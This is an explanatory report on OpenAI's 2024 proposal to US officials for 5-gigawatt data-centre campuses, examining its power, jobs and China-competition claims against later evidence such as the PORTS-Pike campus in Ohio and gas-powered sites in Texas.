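# OpenAI's 2024 proposal to US officials for 5-gigawatt data centres

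## What OpenAI proposed in September 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave Biden administration officials a fifteen-page document titled *Infrastructure is Destiny*. In it OpenAI argued for new American data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Each would need 5 gigawatts of power, about the output of five nuclear reactors. OpenAI said they would help the United States stay ahead of China in AI and would bring jobs and growth. Nobody had built a data centre anywhere near that size, and energy executives said that powering even one would be hard. In January 2025 OpenAI and three partners announced the Stargate Project, a venture to build data centres in the United States. By December 2026 OpenAI had leased a campus larger than 5 gigawatts, though no site of that size was running yet.

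### How much 5 gigawatts is

A watt is a rate of one joule of energy per second. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of a typical nuclear reactor (Mueller, 2021, *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?*). Energy is the rate multiplied by time, so a 100-watt bulb that burns for ten hours uses one kilowatt-hour (Clement, 2001, *What's a watt?*). A 5 GW site running at full power all year would use 5 GW × 8,760 hours = 43,800 gigawatt-hours, or 43.8 terawatt-hours (TWh).

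The 43.8 TWh figure is an upper limit, since no site runs at full load every hour of the year. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all the world's data centres in 2025 at 485 TWh, so one such campus would add about 9%. At Clement's figure of roughly 10 megawatt-hours a year for an American household, 43.8 TWh would supply more than 4 million homes. News reports in 2024 mostly said "almost 3 million", which implies closer to 15 megawatt-hours per household.

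How much larger 5 GW was than the data centres of 2024 depends on the comparison, and press reports used several. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers*, wrote that it was as much as 100 times what a standard large data centre requires, which implies 50 megawatts (MW) for the standard one. The IEA gives 10 to 25 MW for traditional data centres and more than 100 MW for large AI ones; 5 GW is 50 times the capacity of a 100 MW site. Perhaps the most useful comparison is with Microsoft, whose data centres worldwide had a combined capacity of 5 GW at the start of 2024, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics.

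A data centre's power figure can refer to its IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers alone, or to its total draw, which also includes cooling and other overheads. If the overheads come to a fifth of the computers' load, a campus with 5 GW of IT capacity draws 6 GW. Companies quote both figures, often without a label, and OpenAI did not specify which one it meant. Its proposal put 2 million GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing when AI models are trained and run) in one campus, which comes to 2,500 watts for each. A single GPU of that year used much less, so the 5 GW has to cover at least the servers and networking around the chips, but it is unclear whether it also covers the cooling.

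### From chip factories to American data centres

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had first tried to raise money for chip factories. Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*, reported that he wanted a global network of these factories because he expected a shortage of AI chips near the end of the decade. Each factory can cost tens of billions of dollars. Altman had been working on the idea before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, and resumed when he returned. He had talked to SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, and to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The talks with G42 alone concerned $8 billion to $10 billion.

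*Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024), a New York Times story reprinted by the Oman Observer, describes a larger plan, drawing on interviews with nine people close to the discussions. From late 2023 Altman pitched investors in the United Arab Emirates, chipmakers in Asia and officials in Washington on a joint effort to build chip factories and data centres around the world. The Emirates would pay for the factories and, because it had spare electricity, host some of the data centres. At the headquarters of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, Altman told executives that the plan would take $7 trillion, many years and 36 new chip plants. The executives thought this absurd and, according to one source, began calling him a "podcasting bro".

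The $7 trillion figure became public in February 2024, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to that much. Fortune (2024) calculated that this was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. Altman denied it the next month, saying in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* that he "never said, like, 'We're raising $7 trillion'". An OpenAI spokesperson later told the Times that the company had never considered multitrillion-dollar projects and was exploring something "on the scale of hundreds of billions", though she said everyone's combined spending on AI infrastructure could reach trillions over several decades.

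These accounts can largely be reconciled. Within days of the Journal's story, The Information reported that Altman had privately described the $7 trillion as the total that all participants would have to invest over several years in land, power, data centres and chips. If so, he did use the number, as the Times's sources said, but was not trying to raise that sum. The spokesperson's "never considered" is harder to reconcile with the TSMC meeting, unless she meant only OpenAI's own share.

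The 5 GW figure had been in the press since March 2024, when The Information reported on a possible project of that size with Microsoft, also called Stargate, according to Data Center Dynamics. That spring, according to the Times story, OpenAI executives proposed to Japanese officials that data centres there run on nuclear plants idle since the 2011 Fukushima disaster. One official laughed when they mentioned 5 GW. A person familiar with the meeting said the request was for about a thousand times the power of an average data centre. In Germany, the company explored a North Sea site that would use 7 GW of offshore wind power.

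Political concerns then shifted the plan towards the United States. Some White House officials and congressional leaders feared that infrastructure in the Emirates could give China a back door to important technology, and American companies would also need export approval to build there. On 3 September 2024, Bloomberg's *Altman Infrastructure Plan Aims to Spend Tens of Billions in US* (2024) reported that the plan would now start in US states and cost tens of billions of dollars, with likely backers from Canada, Korea, Japan and the Emirates. OpenAI executives had by then met the National Security Council about the foreign money. They told officials that the plan would bring America capital that might otherwise go to China.

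### The White House roundtable and Bloomberg's report

On 12 September 2024 the administration met industry leaders to discuss power, permits and workers for large AI data centres. The White House published the full guest list. Altman attended, as did the chief executives of Nvidia, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services and senior executives of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The heads of the data centre operators CoreWeave and QTS, the power companies AES and Exelon, and the Electric Power Research Institute also attended. The officials present were the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, the secretaries of energy and commerce, Jennifer Granholm and Gina Raimondo, and the president's economic and climate advisers.

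The main result was a Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure. The National Economic Council, the National Security Council and the deputy chief of staff's office would lead it, coordinate policy across agencies and look for places where federal law needed changing. Other measures were more modest:

- The Permitting Council, a federal body that speeds up reviews of large projects, would set timetables for agency decisions with the developers.
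- The Department of Energy would create a team for data-centre companies and keep helping them to reuse closed coal sites, which already have grid connections.
- The Army Corps of Engineers would identify existing nationwide permits that could shorten construction.

The administration offered no new money for data centres themselves and did not mention a particular size. The large cloud companies repeated their promises to reach net zero emissions.

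In a public statement that day, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Nvidia Executives Discuss AI Infrastructure Needs With Biden Officials* (2024), OpenAI said that "infrastructure is destiny" and spoke of a possible 40,000 jobs across several states. According to the Times's sources, Altman told officials in the meeting that AI data centres would help to reindustrialise America and create as many as 500,000 jobs.

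Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* was the first report of how much power OpenAI proposed for each site. It appeared twelve days after the roundtable, on the evening of 24 September in the US (1:04 a.m. UTC on the 25th, according to the copy at Bloomberg Law). Bloomberg's reporters had seen the document and wrote that OpenAI shared it after the roundtable, whereas the Times's sources said Altman presented it there. CNBC's story on the meeting, which survives as NBC Philadelphia's *Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google execs meet with White House*, already mentions that officials had received OpenAI's estimates of jobs and output for a "large-scale data center". Officials therefore probably had the analysis in some form by about 12 September, though the finished document may have reached them later.

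### The campus and the request

OpenAI justified the size in one sentence. It had estimated from the trend in how much computing the most advanced AI models needed that a 5 GW campus (several data-centre buildings that share land and a power supply) would meet the projected requirements. It did not show the calculation.

| Feature | OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Floor area | 30 million square feet (about 2.8 million square metres) |
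| Chips | 2 million GPUs |
| Investment | $100 billion |
| Annual revenue | $40 billion |
| Annual costs | $27.97 billion |
| Construction workers | 14,000 |
| Permanent employees | 4,000 (80 for each 100 MW) |

A single OpenAI campus would have had more than three quarters of the floor space of all the data centres and offices of Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, which Data Center Dynamics put at 38.2 million square feet in 2023. The $40 billion revenue figure comes from OpenAI's internal analysis. According to the Times, the whole company was then taking in a little over $3 billion a year and spending about $7 billion. Taken at face value, the figures leave $12 billion a year after costs on an outlay of $100 billion. OpenAI did not break down the costs, and the return depends heavily on whether they include replacing the chips as they age.

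The company then estimated how one campus would affect employment and output in each of twelve "example states": Arizona, California, Nevada, Texas, Georgia, North Carolina, West Virginia, Michigan, Ohio, Wisconsin, New York and Pennsylvania. It used an input-output model, a table of what industries buy from one another, to trace how the spending would spread. The company did not identify a site, a power supplier or a builder.

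OpenAI's request to the government was just as general. The company called for "policies that support new energy and data center capacity" and for a partnership between government and industry that would attract investment and speed up construction, but it didn't propose a specific law or amount of spending.

OpenAI gave specifics in November. In its *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth*, a letter to the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, it asked for grants, incentives and regulatory reform. Its main complaint was about transmission. A gas or solar plant takes under two years to build, it wrote, but the lines that carry the power can take ten or more. It also estimated that AI might need 100 GW of new North American capacity by 2030, the equivalent of twenty 5 GW campuses. Nine days later OpenAI (2024) published an "infrastructure blueprint"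 that set out a programme. It proposed that states and the federal government create AI economic zones with faster permits, and that Congress pass a National Transmission Highway Act to provide money and authority for power lines, fibre and gas pipelines. The federal government would commit to buying energy from expensive private projects so that investors would fund them, and civilian reactor builders would draw on the Navy's experience with small reactors.

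### One site or several

OpenAI's document gave no number of sites, though headlines in September 2024 referred to data centres in the plural. It described an analysis of "building 5GW data centers in various locations across the US", but every estimate in it is for one campus in one state, and the twelve states are most naturally read as possible locations for a campus. The only count came from Joe Dominguez, the chief executive of the nuclear operator Constellation Energy, who told Bloomberg he had heard that Altman was talking about five to seven. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans told the same reporters that the company aimed to start with one and perhaps expand from there.

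Data Center Dynamics first reported the proposal as a pitch for multiple sites, then amended the article and its headline after a source familiar with the plans objected. The source said the document concerned one potential facility and its effects in Wisconsin, California, Texas and Pennsylvania. A source also told the publication that the 5 GW figure was not definitive but "illustrative of the level of scale we and many believe is needed". The best-supported version of the proposal is therefore one campus of about 5 GW, in a state still to be chosen, with more to follow if it worked.

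The September reporting named four states, while the document names twelve. The source may have given only a few examples, as CNBC's report introduced the same four with "such as", or the text may have changed. The public copy, which OpenAI linked in its 4 November letter to the Commerce Department (OpenAI 2024), has September 2024 on its cover. However, its file name contains "10.09.24", which in American order is 9 October, after Bloomberg's story. The document says OpenAI had made its 5 GW estimate "at the time we undertook the analysis", which sounds like a hedge added later. The output figures for construction in New York and North Carolina also differ slightly between the summary table and the state pages, which could be due to revision or an error. The version that officials read may therefore differ from the public one in some details, although the $100 billion, the 2 million chips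 and the 5 GW all appear in the Times's September account.

Altman's figure of 500,000 jobs is the best hint that he had more than one campus in mind. OpenAI estimated that a single campus in operation would support between about 32,000 and 49,000 jobs, including those at suppliers and local shops. Its estimates for all twelve example states add up to about 496,000, though nobody at OpenAI has confirmed that Altman's figure came from this sum. If it did, he was describing a 5 GW campus in each of those states, 60 GW in all, while the company's immediate plan was for one campus.

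## The case for building: competition with China, jobs and growth

OpenAI's case for the campuses rests on four claims: the most advanced AI models would soon need 5 GW sites; investors would fund Chinese-backed projects if they did not fund American-backed ones; China was already building faster; and each campus would enrich its host state. The promise of jobs could hold even if the claims about China were false, and vice versa, so each claim needs to be tested separately.

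### Whether AI models need a campus that large

Besides its own unexplained estimate, OpenAI cited two outside forecasts of demand. Goldman Sachs expected US data centres to need about 47 GW of additional capacity through 2030, and the research firm Yole expected annual sales of AI chips to pass $230 billion in 2029. Both forecasts cover the whole industry, so they support building many data centres but not putting 5 GW in one place. A single huge site helps mainly with training, because the chips working on one model constantly exchange data. A company can answer users' queries from many smaller sites.

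OpenAI did not say when models would need the campus. It priced the campus's operation in 2028 dollars to allow for construction, so it presumably expected the first one to be running around then. By December 2026, the leading labs had continued to train better models without a site of that size, so they did not yet need one, though they could still need one by 2028.

Total demand grew much faster than the forecasts OpenAI quoted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. OpenAI (2026) announced a lease of about 8 GW of IT capacity at PORTS-Pike, a future campus in Pike County, Ohio, and gave both "frontier training" and demand for its products as reasons. The company evidently still wants very large sites, though it did not say how much of the capacity a single training run would use.

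### "No third option"

OpenAI estimated that infrastructure funds worldwide held $175 billion in uncommitted money. It wrote that this money would go either to US-backed projects or to China-backed ones that would use AI to entrench autocratic power, with "no third option".

The sum would not pay for two campuses at $100 billion each. According to OpenAI's footnote, it also covers funds that invest in energy, telecommunications and utilities generally. If such a fund turned down a data centre in Ohio, it could buy a wind farm in Spain or a power line in Texas. OpenAI offered no evidence that the fund would choose a Chinese AI project instead.

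A "US-backed" project could also be outside the United States. The September document refers to "US-backed global infrastructure projects", and OpenAI's November 2024 Infrastructure Blueprint described the same $175 billion as money that projects abroad would attract. Altman's earlier plan for data centres in the Emirates would have qualified. So even if investors had only two options, that would not be a reason to build in Texas rather than Abu Dhabi.

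The claim is more plausible for chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon, so a country that wants a large AI system must mostly choose between American chips and those Huawei can sell it. The claim is less clear-cut for the location of the computers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will have about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2031, Europe 5% and other countries outside the US 11%, so Europe and those other countries together would have about as much as China.

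Infrastructure funds also turned out not to be the decisive source of money. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. At the current rate of AI spending, the funds' $175 billion would last about two months.

### Whether China is building faster

OpenAI's evidence on power was mostly about nuclear reactors. In September it wrote that China had just approved 11 reactors at a cost of at least $31 billion, and in November that China had 23 under construction against "only a handful" in the US. It took the figures from Bloomberg and the US Energy Information Administration. China's nuclear fleet has kept growing. *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026), a report of official data in the state newspaper Global Times,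 gives a nuclear capacity of 66 GW. This is up 8.6% in a year, an increase of about 5 GW, which is roughly the power that one of OpenAI's proposed data centres would need.

Counting reactors greatly understates how fast China builds power plants, because nuclear power is less than 2% of its generating capacity. China added roughly 550 GW of total capacity in 2025, close to ten times what the US added, according to *China's Power Buildout Is Leaving the US Behind*, a note from the investment firm Apollo. Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) reports that China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the US that year and plans to add another 1,500 GW of capacity by 2030.

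Capacity figures somewhat overstate China's new power supply, because most of the new plants are solar and wind farms, which run at full output only part of the time. Chinese plants of all types produced the equivalent of 1,392 hours at full output in the first half of 2026, about a third of the hours available. A data centre runs day and night. Chacko (2026), in *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled*, reports that the US has overtaken China in new gas-fired generation, with 378 GW under development. Much of that capacity is still only planned.

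OpenAI wrote that China was second to the US in computing and on target for 300 exaflops by 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, but the figure means little without the precision of the numbers used, which OpenAI left out. The Chinese target was for 32-bit numbers, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). China later reported a total for 16-bit numbers, which AI chips process much faster. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives that total as 788 exaflops in June 2025. Because the precisions differ, comparing the two figures doesn't show whether China met the target.

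Estimates of AI chips are more informative and show a large American lead. In May 2025 the US had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later estimated from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

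China's main difficulty is making chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips need, its 2028 output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

China is building power plants much faster than the US, but AI computing much more slowly. OpenAI's argument works only if a power shortage holds back the US before China overcomes its chip shortage. The company has since made that case more directly, warning of an "electron gap" between the countries. Joe Dominguez of Constellation agreed in April 2026 that the US was "very behind" on building power. But in Semafor's *Constellation CEO says US not ‘going to win’ race with China* (2026), he said the US should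 use the spare capacity in its existing grid, since it could not win a race to build.

OpenAI also listed Chinese models that it rated as equal to GPT-4o, its main model at the time. If Chinese labs had come that close with far less computing, then computing mattered less than the 5 GW estimate implied, though catching up usually takes fewer resources than leading.

### From argument to policy requests

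In its Infrastructure Blueprint, OpenAI turned this case into five requests and emphasised energy: "Energy above all is critical to the US maintaining its lead." In response to China's speed, it proposed AI economic zones with faster permits and a National Transmission Highway Act. To show why the Act was necessary, it cited estimates that about 700 GW of solar, 400 GW of storage and more than 200 GW of wind were waiting to connect to the American grid.

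OpenAI proposed the federal energy purchases because it was worried about where capital would go. For the same reason, it proposed a compact in which the countries of the Western Hemisphere would share capital, supply chains and skilled workers. It suggested that the compact could later include other allies, including the United Arab Emirates. Its request to use the Navy's expertise, drawn from about 100 small reactors at sea, was a response to China's nuclear programme.

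OpenAI attached local benefits to several of its proposals. States that subsidised a project could demand a share of its computing for their public universities, for example to apply AI to farming in Kansas. Families could spend tax-favoured education savings on training as electricians or heating technicians.

The Blueprint does not mention a 5 GW campus. The faster permits and new power lines it requests would help a developer of ten 500-megawatt sites just as much, so asking for them can be sensible even if the estimate behind the September proposal was wrong.

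### How OpenAI estimated jobs and growth

OpenAI's input-output model came from IMPLAN, a company that sells regional economic data and software. The model's table gives each industry's purchases per dollar of its output. Suppose firms in a state buy 30 cents of goods from other firms there for every dollar they sell. A dollar of new spending leads to 30 cents of orders for suppliers, who place 9 cents of orders with their own suppliers, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about $1.43.

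With many industries the sum has the same form. If A is the table of purchases per dollar and d the new spending in each industry, total output is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying each industry's output by its jobs per dollar gives employment. Economists call the jobs at the site direct, those at suppliers indirect, and those that depend on workers spending their wages induced. For Texas OpenAI estimated:

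| Phase | Direct | Indirect | Induced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 14,000 | 8,378 | 21,962 | 44,340 |
| Operation | 4,000 | 27,933 | 16,346 | 48,279 |

The construction jobs end when the building work does, so the two totals do not add up to a single workforce.

In the model, each job at the operating campus supports about 11 elsewhere in Texas. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) cites research that found much lower ratios, about 1.6 local service jobs for each new job in industries that sell beyond their area and about 2.5 for each new job in high technology, although those studies count jobs differently. The campus's ratio is so high because the model calculates jobs from spending, and OpenAI assumed annual costs of $27.97 billion, or $7 million per employee. At an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour, a full year's electricity would account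 for only about $2.6 billion of that. If much of the rest went on replacement chips, most of the money spent on them would leave Texas.

The estimate that Texas's GDP would grow by $20.4 billion a year depends even more on the assumption that the campus earns $40 billion in revenue. GDP counts what a business earns minus what it pays other businesses, so it includes profit. If the model counted all of the campus's $12 billion surplus in Texas, the surplus makes up 59% of the gain. If revenue were $30 billion and costs stayed the same, the gain would fall by about half. Workers would receive $4.15 billion, and the profits would go to the owners, who may live outside Texas.

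OpenAI called its estimates "intentionally low" because they left out new power plants and chip factories. That description is fair for power plants, since building them would employ many people. The construction estimate also excluded purchases of computers, networking equipment and software, but this is realistic for a state that doesn't make them.

Other features of the method push the estimates up. According to IMPLAN, its model assumes unlimited supplies of workers and materials, holds prices fixed, and does not subtract money diverted from other projects. The model therefore counts an electrician's move from a hospital project to the data centre as a new job and does not deduct the delay to the hospital. IMPLAN tells analysts to allow for such effects themselves or to say that they have not. OpenAI linked to IMPLAN's list of assumptions and made no adjustment, but still headed its table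 of operating jobs "Net new jobs created/supported".

It also printed GDP to the nearest dollar, which suggests more precision than the method can have. The summary table and the state pages differ by about $26 million for New York and $30 million for North Carolina, but these differences are under half a percent and do not affect the argument.

### The forecasts against PORTS-Pike

PORTS-Pike allows a rough check, since Ohio was one of the twelve example states. OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs there during a six-year build and 2,500 permanent ones. The site will have 8 GW of IT capacity and 10 GW of new generation, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). OpenAI did not say in 2024 whether its 5 GW meant IT capacity or total draw, so the table compares both, using generation as a proxy for total draw.

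| Measure | 2024 proposal | PORTS-Pike, by IT capacity | PORTS-Pike, by generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs per 100 MW | 80 | 31 | 25 |
| Construction jobs per GW | 2,800 | 4,375 | 3,500 |
| Cost per GW | $20 billion | up to $62.5 billion | up to $50 billion |
| GPUs per GW | 400,000 | about 350,000 | about 280,000 |

The fall in permanent jobs is the clearest result. At the 2024 rate, the Ohio campus would employ 6,400 people. The rise in construction jobs is less certain, because OpenAI did not say whether the figure of 35,000 is a peak or a total over six years, or whether it includes the people who will build the power plants.

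The cost figure is a New York Times estimate of up to $500 billion, which Nelson repeats in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County* without saying what it covers. Nvidia's figures also suggest a high cost. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia expects each generation of its equipment at the site to comprise about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. Those figures appear to refer to the initial 4.25 GW, which works out to $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the computing equipment alone would cost about twice what OpenAI had allowed for an entire campus. The number of GPUs is closer to the forecast, but a chip installed in 2028 will do far more work than one from 2024, so the count is a poor guide to computing capacity.

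### What studies of existing data centres have found

Alex de Vries, founder of the research company Digiconomist, doubted that the data centres would create the promised jobs as soon as the proposal became public. He told Meyer that experience in Scandinavia suggested data centres created fewer jobs than developers claimed, and that the industry was "not delivering as much as is promised". He gave no figures, but economists have since produced some.

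Estimates of how many jobs data centres create vary a good deal with the method. In a draft from May 2026, Bahar and Wright compared counties that gained their first large data centre with similar counties that had none. They found about 4,400 extra private-sector jobs in the median county after six years, some 500 of them in the information sector. They then enlarged the sample and compared places that got a data centre with places where developers had announced one and cancelled it. This is a better test, since companies tend to choose counties that are already growing. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports a revised result of roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, with no change in wages. The estimate may have dropped partly because the new figure seems to cover only data processing and telecommunications.

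Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, used historical access to fibre-optic lines and educated urban populations to separate the effect of data centres from the reasons companies chose a county. They estimated that when a county's cumulative data-centre revenue rose about 2.7-fold, total employment rose 3.9% between 1995 and 2020. Comparing counties only within the same state cut the estimate to 2.6%, which was not statistically significant. A later version with a different measure of fibre access again found gains in employment and wages, along with higher house and electricity prices. For Texas, Bahar and Wright cite a 2024 study by Hicks that found no measurable effect on total employment.

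De Vries was therefore right that developers oversell the jobs, though most of these studies find some gains. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* reports that Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found employment rose about 3.5% in the average host county, but counties outside metropolitan areas saw no measurable gain. Rural sites often employ fewer than 100 permanent staff and bring in specialists from elsewhere. Pike County, Ohio, is also rural, but with 2,500 permanent jobs its campus would be far larger than any in these studies, so their results may not apply there.

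## Whether 5 gigawatts could be supplied to one site

The energy experts who doubted OpenAI's proposal in September 2024 made three separate claims: that engineers could not supply 5 GW to a single data centre at all, that they could not do it soon enough to matter for national security, and that the grid and its other customers should not have to carry such a load. A working 5 GW campus would disprove the first claim, but it could still arrive too late or raise other customers' bills.

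### What the critics said in 2024

Joe Dominguez of Constellation made the first two claims. He told Bloomberg that nobody had ever done such a thing and said, "I don't believe it's feasible as an engineer". He also said it was "certainly not possible" in time to help with national security. The five to seven sites he had heard about would need 25 to 35 GW in total, and 35 GW is more than a third of the capacity of all American nuclear plants. It is unclear whether he would also have ruled out a single campus, and he did not name a component or physical limit that would make one impossible.

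In June 2024 John Ketchum, the chief executive of the power company NextEra, said that technology companies had asked NextEra to find sites for 5 GW of demand, about as much as the city of Miami uses. He thought such a site would take some work to find, though places with room for 1 GW existed. A 5 GW site would need new wind and solar farms, batteries and a grid connection.

Alex de Vries of Digiconomist was more concerned that the load would be constant. Grids keep spare capacity for peaks in demand, but a data centre runs day and night. He asked Meyer how many grids have "an entire Miami in spare capacity, all the time". He also said that seven sites would use more than 1% of the world's electricity, twice as much as New York State uses.

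The first of those figures is about right if the sites always run at full power. Seven sites would then use 35 GW × 8,760 hours, or about 307 TWh a year, which is about 1% of the roughly 30,000 TWh the world generates. At 60% of capacity, the average that the Virginia utility Dominion gives for the data centres it serves, they would use 184 TWh, or 0.6%. Sites full of expensive AI chips probably run closer to capacity. A share of world consumption doesn't show whether one site could get 5 GW.

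Both executives had commercial interests at stake. Constellation had just agreed to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Many new power plants would compete with its existing ones, but it also stood to gain from data centres' demand for power, so Dominguez also had reason to encourage the plan. Ketchum's company builds wind and solar farms, which he recommended. De Vries ran a research company and was not offering to supply the power.

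### Independent estimates

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how much power a training run would need and how much one site could get. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 GPUs. At 1,700 watts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment, that took 27 MW. If the growth in training compute continued on trend, the largest training run of 2030 would need 5,000 times as much computing. Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by then, simpler arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B, or about 6 GW.

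Epoch AI looked at Northern Virginia, where nearly 300 data centres shared about 5 GW of capacity and utilities' forecasts implied about 10 GW by 2030. It concluded that campuses of 1 to 5 GW would likely be possible by then. The upper end is less well supported, because part of the evidence for it was the reported plan by Microsoft and OpenAI to build a campus of that size.

The study is also relevant to Dominguez's engineering objection. He was right that supplying 5 GW to one customer would be new, since the largest industrial users, such as aluminium smelters, draw about 1 GW. But at least 27 American power plants could each generate more than 2.5 GW, and the Grand Coulee Dam could generate 6.8 GW, so engineers already knew how to produce that much power in one place and transmit it elsewhere. Using 5 GW at a single campus would be difficult but not obviously impossible.

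Epoch AI doubted that a new on-site plant could supply more than 3 GW by 2030, since the most recent American plants of that size had taken around five years to build. It expected larger campuses to use the grid. By contrast, Tim Fist and Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argued in *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* that the country would need 5 GW clusters within five years, and that on-site generation was the most viable way to power them. They thought gas could come first, followed by geothermal plants and small reactors. They considered wind and solar mostly unsuitable because data centres need power around the clock. Their 5 GW clusters could be spread over several campuses, which would be easier to supply than OpenAI's single site.

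Bye reviewed this evidence in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, after the Stargate Project was announced. She thought at least one 5 GW site by 2030 was possible but not certain, and more than three highly unlikely. Researchers told her that permits were the main obstacle.

In *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (2025), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues judged the Rockport power plant in Indiana the most feasible single site, estimating that it could offer 4.2 GW of firm capacity (power available at any hour) by 2030. They rated the former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, now the site of PORTS-Pike, as having medium potential, which federal investment could raise to high. In *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026),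 RAND scored 22 sites on energy supply, infrastructure, environment and governance. Most had only moderate potential, though Stargate in Texas was among the highest.

RAND's estimate for the country as a whole is more encouraging. According to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?*, RAND expects planned projects to add about 82 GW of net available capacity by 2030, after allowing for cancellations, retirements and unreliable output. One 5 GW campus would use 6% of that and seven would use 43%, while other users also need new power. The estimates therefore broadly support Dominguez's view of the five to seven sites he had heard about, but not of a single site.

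### Why on-site generation is faster

OpenAI came closest to replying in its November 2024 letter to the Commerce Department. The company did not dispute that the grid was slow, but blamed transmission lines, which can take ten years or more, rather than gas or solar plants, which take "under two years".

A long transmission line needs approval from every jurisdiction it crosses and rights over each piece of private land. IFP cites a line from Kansas to Indiana that needs the agreement of 1,700 landowners and has been stuck for over a decade. OpenAI added that the parties must also agree which customers will pay for a line through higher bills. New power plants have also recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. A plant beside the data centre avoids most of this. Its fuel comes by pipeline, and the developer can add generators as each building is finished.

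Building gas plants to supply the site would cost little compared with the campus itself. Epoch AI estimated that a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt of capacity, or $2,500 with equipment to capture 95% of its carbon dioxide. At those prices, 5 GW would cost about $4.5 billion, or $12.5 billion with carbon capture, excluding fuel. OpenAI expected to spend $100 billion on the whole campus.

OpenAI's "under two years" figure is optimistic for large gas plants. The 3.6 GW West County Energy Center in Florida took five years from its permit, according to Bye. A 1.35 GW plant that received its loan in October 2025 is due to start generating in 2029 (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan*, 2025). Smaller generators are quicker to install, which is one reason data-centre developers buy hundreds of them.

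Solar farms are quick to build but need storage. Bye estimated that batteries holding ten hours of power for a 5 GW campus would cost over $5 billion, not much more than the gas plant. Ten hours would cover most nights but not a week of cloud, so the campus would still need another source. An off-grid gas plant also needs backup, though less of it. The campus can't draw on the grid when a generator fails, so the developer has to install spare generators.

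### What companies have permitted and built

By December 2026, developers had planned several sites with more than 5 GW of gas generation each. Thomas (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that Amazon was behind GW Ranch, an off-grid campus in West Texas. Plautz (2026) reported in *Texas approves data center behemoth's massive gas power play* that the developer Fermi America could install 93 turbines at its campus outside Amarillo. OpenAI has two large gas-powered campuses planned or under construction.

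| Campus | Company | Gas capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | OpenAI | up to 9.2 GW | first 1.7 GW plant under state review |
| GW Ranch, Texas | Amazon | 7.65 GW | permit issued in January |
| Project Matador, Texas | Fermi America | over 5 GW | permit approved in February |
| Stargate Frontier, Texas | OpenAI | 2.58 GW | permit issued in November, campus under construction |

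Stargate Frontier, in Shackelford County, is the further along of the two OpenAI sites. Thomas reported in November that the power company VoltaGrid has a permit to install 620 gas engines there, of about 4 MW each, with a total capacity of 2,582 MW. VoltaGrid's earlier permit, for 709 MW, covered less than half of what the campus needs. The developer, Vantage, was putting up all ten buildings before the larger permit arrived, so it was counting on the state to approve the power.

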